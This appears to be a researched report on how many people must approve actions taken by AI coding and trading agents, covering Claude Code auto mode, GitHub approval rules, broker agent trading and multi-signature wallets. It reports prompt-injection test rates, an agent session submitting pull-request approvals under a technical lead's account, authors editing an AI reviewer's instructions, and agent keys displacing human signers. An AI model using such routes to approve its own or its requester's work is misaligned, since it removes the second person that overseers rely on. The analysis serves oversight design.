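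Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios and running each ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The test is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's classifier adds, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same Claude models without it. It is more informative about Auto-review, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by roughly 70%, from 19.03% in Full Access mode to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

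### Many users had already removed the prompts

People were asked for approval less often than the old default suggested. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule, which lets shell commands run without asking. Few of these rules were narrow, since 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

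In addition, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% figure doesn't mean that most sessions ran without prompts, since some of those users did so only once. The 25% figure is more informative, because nearly every command in those sessions ran without a person approving it individually.

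Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file gave standing permission to launch another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

The figures support the new default these companies were arguing for, but they are plausible, since a developer who must answer dozens of prompts a day has an obvious reason to get rid of the prompts. For developers who had already done so, auto mode adds a check. It ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the classifier reviews commands that nobody was reviewing before. The number of people approving those commands is still 0, but the session is probably safer.

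The change takes control away from developers who did read the prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the first version that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. It later defended the new default partly with evidence that such people are rare, including a 97% approval rate and an experiment with 1,053 testers. The section "Do human approvals catch what they are meant to catch?" examines that evidence.

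### One person before and after

The prompt let Ana catch her own mistakes. It also made it harder for an outsider to run a command by planting instructions in a web page, since the command still needed her approval. It didn't hinder a thief at her keyboard, who could answer the prompt too. Removing the prompt takes away Ana's chance to review a command before it runs, but the prompt never required a second person's approval.

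The change makes the next check more important. Nuro, which Anthropic names as a customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests ready for review in the morning. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests, though some of that difference may reflect who chose to use it. If auto mode does cause the increase, a reviewer like Ben who used to see forty changes a week now sees fifty, and for many of them he is the first person to look at anything the agent did.

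A deployment can drop routine prompts and still keep one for a consequential step. In PegasusAI Studio, a platform for scientific workflows, users must confirm a workflow submission even if they have turned off confirmation for routine shell commands (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). The burden is small because one submission can start a great deal of work. In one case, an agent repaired a failed reconstruction of a black-hole image and resubmitted it in a single submission that covered 55 computing jobs.

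The platform has not moved any class of action to "autopilot", the level at which an agent acts without confirmation. Thareja and colleagues first want evidence that an agent can carry out the action reliably without human correction. The platform records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it, but they had no such feedback to analyse when they wrote the paper. So far, the platform has been used mainly by its developers and their collaborators, so it is not known whether a larger group would tolerate the confirmation prompts or look for ways around them.

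Even here, at least one person must approve what the agent does. The agent acts under the user's identity, and the scheduler records its jobs as the user's own. Someone is therefore answerable for each job, but nobody can tell from the scheduler's record alone whether a person or an agent submitted it.

The table covers only controls on the developer's side, before any merge rule applies. It describes Codex as of April 2026, Copilot as of June 2026, and the other two as of November 2026.

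| Tool | Default per-action count | Minimum people | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | 0 for most actions | 1 | The developer; an administrator can set the starting mode or disable auto mode; Anthropic sets the built-in default |
| Codex | 0 inside the sandbox, 1 outside it | 1 | The developer, by choosing Auto-review or Full Access, either of which lowers the count outside the sandbox to 0 |
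| GitHub Copilot (command line and VS Code) | 1 where a prompt appears | 1 | The developer, unless an enterprise administrator forbids skipping prompts |
| PegasusAI Studio | 1 for each workflow submission, 0 for edits in the project folders | 1 | The platform's operators; the user can turn off routine shell prompts but not the one for submissions |

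## How many people approve an agent's code before it is merged?

The permission prompts on Ana's computer involve only Ana. Ben usually gets involved at the pull request, when the code is about to join a branch that other people use. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a team can require one or more approvals at this stage. If the team requires one, merging a change normally takes two people. It takes only one person if GitHub counts Ana's approval of work she asked an agent to do, or if an AI reviewer gives the approval.

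### The required-approvals rule

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository administrator, or someone with a custom role that allows editing the rules, can set how many approving reviews a pull request needs before anyone can merge it into a protected branch. Only reviews from people with write access count. The administrator can also require approval from a code owner, a person or team responsible for particular files.

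On GitHub, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. If Ana writes a change and the rule requires one approval, the per-action count is 1 and the minimum number of people is 2, Ana and a reviewer. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the requirements, so nobody has to click the merge button.

A GitHub branch has no approval rule until someone sets one, and private repositories need a paid plan to do so. A team can also require a pull request without requiring any approval. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced this option for teams that wanted to track changes or run automated tests without holding up merges. Every change then goes through a pull request, but the number of required approvals is 0.

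Several default settings weaken the rule. Administrators are exempt unless the team extends the rule to them, which the section "How can the number of people required be calculated?" covers. Approvals still count after later commits unless the team sets GitHub to dismiss them. If Ben blocks a change by requesting corrections, anyone with write access can dismiss his objection unless the team has restricted who can do so.

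Ben could also push his own code to the branch behind Ana's open pull request and then approve it. Ana is still the author on record, so his approval counts, even though nobody else has read what he added. A separate setting prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. The counts below assume this setting is on and the rule applies to administrators.

GitLab, another code host, offers required approvals in its paid plans. One setting controls whether authors can approve their own changes, and another controls whether people who added commits to a change can approve it. The second would stop Ben from approving his own additions. However, it checks which accounts made the commits, so it would not stop Ana from approving the work of an agent that commits under its own account.

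### Does the approval of the person who asked for the work count?

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, runs on GitHub's servers. When a developer assigns it a bug report, it writes a fix on its own branch and opens a pull request. Copilot is then the author, so a rule that only barred authors from approving their own pull requests would let the developer approve the fix they requested.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that Ana's approval of a pull request she asked Copilot for does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. In 2025, GitHub stopped the requester from approving at all. GitHub says Ana may now submit an approval, which records that she considered the change, but Ben must still approve the change before it is merged. The per-action count is 1 and the minimum number of people is 2, the same as if Ana had written the code herself.

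The agent cannot bypass the rule by pushing straight to the main branch, because GitHub lets it push only to its pull request's branch. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent's commits also name the person who started the task as co-author.

It is unclear whether a reviewer's approval counts if they requested some of the code. Anyone with write access can ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment, and by default Copilot pushes the new code to the same pull request. If Ben does this and then approves the result, his approval probably counts, because GitHub's guides exclude only the person who asked for the pull request.

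GitHub also lets customers run other companies' agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, from its own site in a public preview. Each works through its own GitHub App, an identity for software rather than for a person. GitHub applies to them "the same security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as to Copilot's agent. This probably means that Ana's approval doesn't count for these agents either, but GitHub's statement of the approval rule names only Copilot. A team can check in a few minutes by having the requester approve a trivial change from one of these agents and seeing whether GitHub then allows the merge.

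GitHub doesn't promise this for an agent that a company runs itself and connects through an ordinary bot account or its own app. The agent and Ana then have separate accounts, so Ana's approval should count. The per-action count is still 1, but the minimum number of people is also 1.

In the last arrangement, the agent opens pull requests through the developer's own login, as agents on a developer's computer usually do. GitHub lists Ana as the author, so she cannot approve the pull request and Ben has to, which makes the minimum two people. Sharing an account is therefore stricter here than giving the agent its own, though it makes it harder for Ben to tell what the agent wrote. A company that moves its agents to separate accounts to make its records clearer may unknowingly allow developers to approve their own agents' work.

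### When an agent approves through a person's account

An agent that can open a pull request through a person's account can usually submit reviews through it too. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses company finances for lenders. Manji was the technical lead on a team with two other engineers, and ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through one GitHub account. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls, and had chosen to use approval by someone other than the author as evidence that changes were properly authorised.

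One of the sessions reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals in Manji's name. For most of them, it used a script that approved a change only if every automated check on the latest version had passed. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead.

From 3 to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, excluding routine bot updates. All 263 had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, markers in the pull request showed that an agent had also worked on the code.

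Manji could not identify the agent's approvals from GitHub's records alone, so Manji searched saved session transcripts for approval commands and matched each command to an event in those records. A manual check of 15 approvals found that all were matched correctly.

In some of the 71 approvals, the session passed on a decision Manji had made, and in others Manji had left the decision to the session. Nobody noted which was which, so the number of people who approved each change could be 0 or 1. The rule let a session approve without asking Manji, so one engineer could direct an agent and get its work merged with no second person involved. The rule's per-action count is therefore 0, and its minimum number of people is 1.

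The approvals for the other 192 merges came from the two engineers' accounts, and agents had opened 185 of those pull requests. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported having review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checking their findings and personally deciding whether to approve. A human still makes the decision in this process, but bases it partly on which findings the agents report.

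The same engineer later approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but both were merged without the fix. GitHub has no conditional approval, so a reviewer who wants something done before the merge has to request changes.

Branch protection covered only the main and production branches, so it did not stop an agent from merging seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds on 14 October. Six were merged before the tests on the latest version had begun. The combined change then needed a new approval to enter the main branch, which an engineer gave. This is a defensible way to organise the work, but that approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files at once.

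Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own identities and require approval from a code owner, who must be a person. Agents could still comment on code, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. This should stop an agent from approving in a colleague's name, as long as no agent can use an owner's login. It does not stop an owner from approving work they told an agent to do, so the team would also need a second owner's approval or a rule like the one GitHub applies to Copilot. Bashi AI had not yet tried the remedy when Manji wrote the paper.

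### Copilot's approval can now count

Until September 2026, Copilot's separate code-review feature could only comment on a pull request, not approve it. According to GitHub, these comments did not count towards the required number of approvals or block a merge. GitHub announced the change on 1 September in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not affect the merge, but if an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can submit a formal approval that counts the same as Ben's. New commits cancel that approval, and someone must then ask Copilot for another review. According to GitHub, a review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

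The feature is in public preview on GitHub's paid Copilot plans and is off by default. Administrators control it at three levels:

- For an enterprise, they can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation within it decide.
- For an organisation, they can turn approvals on or off throughout, enable them for chosen repositories, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- For a repository, they can turn approvals on or off and limit which file paths Copilot may approve.

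Suppose Ana's company requires one approval and turns the feature on. Ana opens a pull request, Copilot approves it, and GitHub merges it automatically. The per-action count falls from 1 to 0, and the minimum number of people falls from 2 to 1. The settings still show "one approval", so someone who checks only that number will not see the change.

If the company requires two approvals, Copilot can supply one and Ben must supply the other, so the minimum number of people stays at two. A team that wants Copilot's approval in addition to Ben's can raise the number of required approvals from one to two when it turns the feature on. It can also use the path limit to let Copilot approve documentation while still requiring Ben's approval for payment code. The minimum number of people then depends on which files a change touches.

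GitHub's announcement and its guide to Copilot reviews do not settle whether Copilot may approve code that Copilot wrote. Five days before the announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. The agent and the reviewer use different account names, so the ban on authors approving their own work might not stop the reviewer from approving the agent's code. If GitHub allows this, Ana can request a change that Copilot both writes and approves, and Copilot's approval would count even though hers would not. By default, Copilot's reviewer already checks the coding agent's work before the agent finishes, so another review by the same product may well miss the same problems.

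GitHub advises against letting Copilot give the only required approval, although its settings allow it. Its *Application card* recommends using Copilot's reviews to supplement human ones, "not to replace them", because Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* likewise suggests running Copilot first and leaving the judgement to a person.

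There is a serious case for merging some agent-written code without human approval. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that people tend to approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives little assurance while the queue of waiting changes grows. He would have an independent agent review routine changes and keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code that requires a named person to be accountable. The argument depends on the reviewing agent being independent of the one that wrote the code, and Monperrus lists failures that agents share as an open research question. The argument also covers only the search for faults, which is not the only reason to require human approval.

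### The reviewer's instructions come from the change it reviews

Teams can give Copilot's reviewer written instructions, such as which security checks to apply, in files stored with the code. Copilot used to read these files from the base branch, which the change would be merged into. On 17 July 2026, GitHub switched it to the head branch, which contains the proposed change, so that teams could test new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026).

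The switch made sense when Copilot only commented on changes. Once Copilot can approve them, the switch lets the author of a change edit the instructions Copilot uses to judge it. Ana, or an agent working for her, could add a line saying that missing permission checks on the invoice page are intentional. Copilot would read that line while reviewing the code with the missing checks. It might still object, but Ana has influenced its judgement in a way she could not influence Ben's, so its approval is not independent in the sense used here.

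The influence can be unintentional. Coding agents read some of the same files as the reviewer, including AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and may update them during ordinary work. An agent that misunderstands the invoice system could write its error into one of these files, and the reviewer would then treat the error as fact.

Requiring a person to approve any change to these files would largely close the gap. In its guidance for large customers, GitHub recommends rules that require human review before such files change, and a team can also exclude them from the paths that Copilot may approve. The edited instructions would still affect Copilot's review, but the pull request containing them could not merge until a person had seen them.

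### An earlier route around the second person

Other software could satisfy the required-approvals rule before Copilot could. GitHub Actions runs scripts, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. A developer could write a workflow that approved their own pull request, and GitHub would accept the approval because it came from a different account.

In 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets an organisation stop Actions from approving pull requests, and gave this loophole as the reason. It left such approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so organisations had to find the setting and change it. GitHub is more careful with Copilot, which can't approve pull requests until an administrator allows it. Copilot also examines the code, whereas an author can write a workflow that approves anything. In either case, Ana can satisfy a one-approval rule without Ben.

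### Approvals before and after the merge

Workflows can also have effects before the merge, because they may have access to passwords or permission to change the repository. When Copilot's coding agent pushes code, GitHub by default holds the workflows until a person with write access reviews the change and clicks a button to run them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Removing it lowers the number of people who must approve a workflow run from 1 to 0, but doesn't change the rule for merging.

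The option is meant to save time, because the tests usually run as workflows and Copilot's work cannot be checked until they run. GitHub warns that without the approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. Ben's review would come too late to prevent that.

At Ana's company, merged code reaches customers within minutes. Other companies require a separate approval before deployment, the step that installs new code on the live system. GitHub can hold a deployment until one of several listed reviewers approves it, and can also be set to stop the person who started the deployment from approving it. If Copilot approves Ana's merge but Ben must approve the deployment, one person still has to approve the code before customers use it, and minimum people is 2. A similar-sounding setting requires a successful deployment before merging, but it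 only checks that the code installs on a test system and doesn't require anyone to approve it.

A deployment approval often covers many changes at once. Bashi AI made five releases in twelve weeks through pull requests into a separate production branch. By the end of Manji's study, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached production through these releases. The person who approves such a release can stop it, but is unlikely to examine every change as Ben would.

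### Who reviews agents' pull requests in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from public repositories. Many studies use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. AIDev identifies these from bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add, and information attached to commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). AIDev's more detailed subset contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests in that subset, so averages across it largely reflect how people use Codex.

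The simplest measure is whether the same account submitted and merged a pull request. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that this was true of 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. In these cases, a colleague may still have approved the change before it was merged.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. About 71% of the agent pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI, 34.29% by both people and AI, and 8.08% only by people. So about 30% of all the agent pull requests had a recorded human review. This figure overstates independent scrutiny, because about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, but it also leaves out some maintainers who read code without leaving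 a record.

Neither measure distinguishes Ana from Ben. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. They also found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an outside reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. When counting independent approvals, it is better to treat Ana as the author, because she chose the task and wants it finished.

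The same study found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. Part of this improvement may come from developers reviewing their own agents' work, in which case only one person was involved.

Studies that look for signs of discussion find much less involvement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. That group would include any change that a reviewer read carefully and approved without comment, so the share of unreviewed changes could be much lower. People gave feedback or made corrections in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but in only one of 167 from Codex. Copilot's rule about requesters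 may contribute to this gap, and so may Codex users' ability to correct its work before opening a pull request.

When an agent has its own account, maintainers seem to apply the approval requirement more strictly to its work than to each other's. In a study of fixes for slow code, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Of the pull requests that no third party had approved, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared with 61% of the humans'. Of those merged human pull requests, 88% were merged by the person who wrote them. In a smaller set of paired fixes, 40% of the agents' and 79% of the humans' were merged, but among fixes that a third party had approved, the rates were 95% and 94%.

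In one case from crewAI, an open-source project, an agent's pull request to delete two lines of slow code stalled for lack of approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

This seems to contradict the finding that submitters merge 77.51% of merged agent pull requests. The most likely explanation is that AIDev includes many pull requests that agents prepared and people submitted under their own names. Those people could merge them as they would merge their own work, whereas a bot usually has to wait for someone else. Much of the second person's involvement in these public projects therefore comes from maintainers' caution towards bots, which doesn't affect an agent that uses its owner's account.

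The table assumes one required approval on a protected branch and no separate approval for deployment. It describes GitHub as of autumn 2026. Companies can add their own review rules, as Amazon has. The section "Does agent software remove the second person from two-person controls?" covers Amazon's rules.

| Arrangement on GitHub | Per-action count | Minimum people | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
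| A person writes the code | 1 | 2 | A repository administrator |
| Copilot's agent writes it | 1 | 2 | A repository administrator sets the number; GitHub decides that the requester's approval doesn't count |
| Claude or Codex writes it, run through GitHub | 1 | 2 if GitHub discounts the requester's approval, otherwise 1 | As for Copilot |
| Another agent writes it under its own account | 1 | 1 | A repository administrator, who can require a second approval |
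| An agent writes it under the developer's account | 1 | 2 | A repository administrator |
| An agent may approve through a colleague's account | 0 | 1 | The colleague, by taking away the agent's access |
| A person writes the code and Copilot may approve it | 0 | 1 | Enterprise, organisation and repository administrators |

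## How many people approve a trade placed by an AI agent?

Nobody else has to approve what Ana buys in her own brokerage account, although her company can require Ben's approval before her code merges. The minimum number of people was 1 when she placed trades herself, and it is still 1 when an agent trades for her. The per-action count, however, can fall from 1 to 0. During 2026, Robinhood, Coinbase and Interactive Brokers each gave customers a way to let an agent place orders that nobody has looked at. Banks and trading firms made that change long ago, and their staff approve the trading software and its limits instead of each order.

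### Robinhood's two kinds of agent

In May, the US broker Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Robinhood (2026), the customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can also read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

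Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tool calls in an early version of the product, including one that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. The agent can show Ana the simulated order first, and Robinhood promised such previews "when appropriate" when it announced the product. But if she has told the agent not to ask, it can trade without her confirmation. At launch, then, Robinhood itself didn't require anyone to approve individual orders. It has since begun to add trade approvals for outside agents, although Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that some customers don't have them yet.

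Other limits take the place of approval. If Ana deposits $2,000 and the agent only buys shares, she can lose at most $2,000, but the agent can still make bad trades with that money. Her phone notifies her of each trade after the agent has made it, when it is too late to stop. She can disconnect the agent with one tap, which stops further orders but doesn't undo trades already made.

In September, Robinhood added its own agents, which customers set up inside its app using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Reports differ on whether these agents need approval to trade by default. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can "opt for" a confirmation step, which implies that nobody has to approve a trade by default. Robinhood's product page states that approvals are on by default, and Finder repeats this. Robinhood's description of its own setting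 is better evidence than a journalist's paraphrase, so one person probably has to approve a trade by default.

That default fits badly with a feature called Loops, which Robinhood lists as coming soon. Roberts describes a Loop that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. A sleeping customer cannot approve a trade, so either the order waits until morning or the customer has switched approvals off.

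It is hard to tell how many trades already go through without approval. Finder gives Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Roberts reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day in late September. Most of those transactions can't have been trades, because at that rate, trades averaging only about $53 would total $1.6 billion in a single day. Most were probably requests for prices and account data.

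Robinhood's terms require the customer to "assume all risk" for the agent's orders. Roberts considers the legal position unclear. Robinhood argues that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that relying on one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works reasonably well for an outside agent that the customer chose. It is weaker for the agents in Robinhood's own app, because Robinhood selects the models on offer and the agents, unlike a friend, place the orders.

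### Interactive Brokers and Coinbase

Interactive Brokers, which serves hedge funds and financial advisers as well as individuals, went from requiring one person to approve each AI-placed trade to requiring none in less than five months. When it connected Claude to its accounts on 1 June, the company promised in its press release that "The Client Approves Every Trade" (Interactive Brokers, 2026). The AI could draft an instruction, but the draft went to a tab on the broker's platform and became an order only after the client approved it there. This was a strong form of approval because the client saw the order on the broker's screen rather than in the agent's description of it.

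On 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced what it calls autonomous trading. Eligible clients can authorise a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submit trades that meet criteria the client has defined. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, confirms that these orders do not need approval one by one. The number of people who must approve each trade therefore falls to 0, but only if the client chooses to grant this authority. The AI's trades are then limited by the client's criteria, which are written in ordinary language, instead of by individual approval. "Buy when the price looks weak" leaves far more to the AI than "buy ten shares below $40". Any loss falls first on the client's account.

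At Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, the number of people who must approve a trade placed by ChatGPT depends on how the customer connects it to their account. According to Coinbase's setup guide, the official plugin displays a confirmation card before it places, edits or cancels an order, so one person must approve it. A custom connection to the same account adds no card. ChatGPT may still ask for approval under its own permission settings, but Coinbase doesn't require it to. Some of the riskiest products, including international perpetual futures, work only through the custom connection.

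The number of people who approve a trade also depends on the AI application. When Coinbase tested order placement, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in a single turn. Claude's desktop application refused most orders that its web version would place. With Claude, the count is 1 as long as the application asks Ana to confirm. Coinbase's servers would accept the order without her confirmation, and the next update to the model or application could change whether Claude asks for it.

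Coinbase's spending limits are firmer, because its servers enforce them and neither the agent nor a prompt can change them. The customer can cap the value of a single order and of all orders in any 24 hours. Setting a cap to zero pauses the agent's orders. There is no default cap. The caps don't cover orders that close a position or conversions between currencies, and a market order can cost more than the estimate Coinbase checked.

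When Coinbase launched the service in June, it let customers give the agent either an isolated portfolio or their main account, and promised to add limits on trade size later. The isolated portfolio still covers only spot crypto, meaning coins bought for immediate delivery. An agent that trades US futures needs access to the customer's default portfolio, so customers don't have that separation for the products that can lose money fastest. Coinbase's disclaimer makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising what their agents do.

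### Trading without permission to move money

Charles Schwab, which holds more than $13 trillion in client assets, has been more cautious. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders connect one AI model through a channel that Schwab controls. Schwab handles the login and does not let the model move money in client accounts. Schwab plans to add clients and models in the coming months.

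Schwab also blocks agents that try to log in with a client's password. In *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026), chief executive Rick Wurster says a particular agent may try this 30 to 50 times a week. JPMorgan Chase also blocks outside agents. Financial advisers who use Schwab have a separate, read-only connection to Claude, so an agent cannot trade through it.

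Wurster has said that some clients trade through language models, but it is unclear from his remarks and the description of the pilot whether a client must approve each order, so the number of people who approve a trade could be 0 or 1. The ban on moving money doesn't resolve this, because buying a stock and sending money to someone else are different actions with different controls.

The ban on transfers prevents one kind of serious mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent someone $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. Coinbase has a similar ban, but lets agents buy research data in payments of up to five digital dollars each.

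An agent that can only trade can still lose the money in the account. It might misread an instruction and buy the wrong company. Someone could also trick it into buying a thinly traded stock at an inflated price from a seller who is in on the scheme, so that the money leaves through an ordinary trade. Unlike a ban on transfers, spending caps and per-order approval address that risk.

### What people approve at a trading firm

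When a pension fund sells a million shares, a person decides on the sale, and an algorithm usually splits it into thousands of small orders spread over the day. Other algorithms also choose what to trade, and may send and cancel orders within a fraction of a second. The per-action count for each order is 0, since a person could hardly approve orders at that speed. Regulators accepted this and set requirements for the system that sends the orders.

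The main rule in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange or a similar venue. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance may use the system, and the broker must generally manage these controls itself.

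The rule does not specify how many people must set a threshold or approve a new algorithm. It requires one person, the chief executive, to certify each year that the controls comply. This certification covers all of the year's orders, but the chief executive does not have to approve each one. The rule also helps Ana because a share order from her agent must pass a broker's automatic checks before it reaches an exchange, even if nobody reads the order.

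The EU's rules require people to approve more. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, but not private customers. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it, so the per-action count for the release is 1. The article does not expressly bar the developer from being the designated person. On a literal reading, one person could therefore both develop and authorise the algorithm, and the minimum is also 1. This would be hard to do in a large firm, because a separate article requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance.

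RTS 6 also brings people back at particular moments after the release:

- When an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.
- If the firm's limits block an order and the firm wants to send it anyway, the risk management function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. This is allowed only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.
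- While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

The blocked order is the closest thing in either set of rules to Ben's review of a pull request, because someone has to look at a specific trade before it happens. The wording suggests two people, although it does not say outright that they must be different. Ordinary orders therefore need no approvers, and unusual ones need one or two. A retail broker could do something similar by letting an agent trade freely below a cap and asking the customer to approve anything above it. Coinbase's cap instead blocks larger orders outright.

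An agent built on a language model fits this system less well than a conventional algorithm. A firm can test a conventional algorithm before release and expect it to follow the same rules the next day. A trader can redirect an agent with a sentence, and the agent may respond to a news story that no test included. If every new instruction counts as a substantial update, someone must authorise each one, and the agent becomes much less convenient to use. If no instruction counts, the original authorisation covers trading that the person who gave it could not have foreseen. RTS 6 predates such agents and does not settle which instructions count. The firm's price and size limits apply either way, which is a good reason to keep them outside the agent's control.

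### Knight Capital's missing second review

The system for algorithms depends heavily on how carefully a firm releases its software. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, discovered this on 1 August 2012. The SEC described what happened in its order of October 2013, the first case it brought under the Market Access Rule.

Knight was preparing its order router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it from its servers. In 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

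In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, the switch activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer detected when customers' orders had been filled. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

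The SEC found that "Knight did not have a second technician review this deployment", and that no written procedure required one. In this report's terms, the per-action count for installing the software was 0 and the minimum was 1. Comparing the code on eight servers takes minutes and gives a definite answer, so a second technician could easily have caught the error, but only by checking the servers instead of accepting the first technician's word that the job was done. A short program could have made the same comparison, so this is a stronger argument for a separate check than for a human one.

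Knight lacked other safeguards besides the second review. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, and nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The chief executive's annual certification also fell short, because it described Knight's processes without certifying that the controls met the rule.

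An enforced position limit would have stopped the losses early, whatever their cause, while the second technician could have prevented this fault but perhaps not the next one. The limit is probably more valuable for a firm that no longer approves individual orders, but a person still has to set it and confirm that it is connected.

### Wallets that need several keys

A multi-signature cryptocurrency wallet uses cryptography to enforce how many approvals a payment needs. The wallet lists *n* public keys, each with a matching private key, and the network accepts a payment only if it is signed with at least *k* of the private keys. In a "2-of-3" wallet, any two of the three keys are enough. No administrator can waive the second signature, because the computers that run the network check for it.

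If Ana, Ben and a colleague each hold one key to such a wallet, two of them must sign every payment. The per-action count and the minimum are both 2. But one person can hold several keys, as with accounts, so Ana could keep two keys on two devices and pay herself without anyone else signing.

Agents make this easier to overlook, because giving an agent its own key looks like good practice. Suppose agents hold *a* of the keys and sign whatever Ana asks them to, while each remaining key belongs to a different person, including Ana. People then have to supply only *k* − *a* signatures, or none if *a* is at least *k*. The minimum number of people is also *k* − *a*, but never less than 1, because Ana has to ask the agents to sign. For a 3-of-5 wallet with two agent keys, both numbers are 1, because Ana and her two agents can supply the three signatures the network requires. In many wallets, the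 same signatures are enough to change the list of keys, so she could also remove Ben.

An agent's key can block a theft that Ana attempts if someone else controls the agent and it signs only payments to known suppliers. The agent then limits what Ana can do, but it still doesn't count as a second person.

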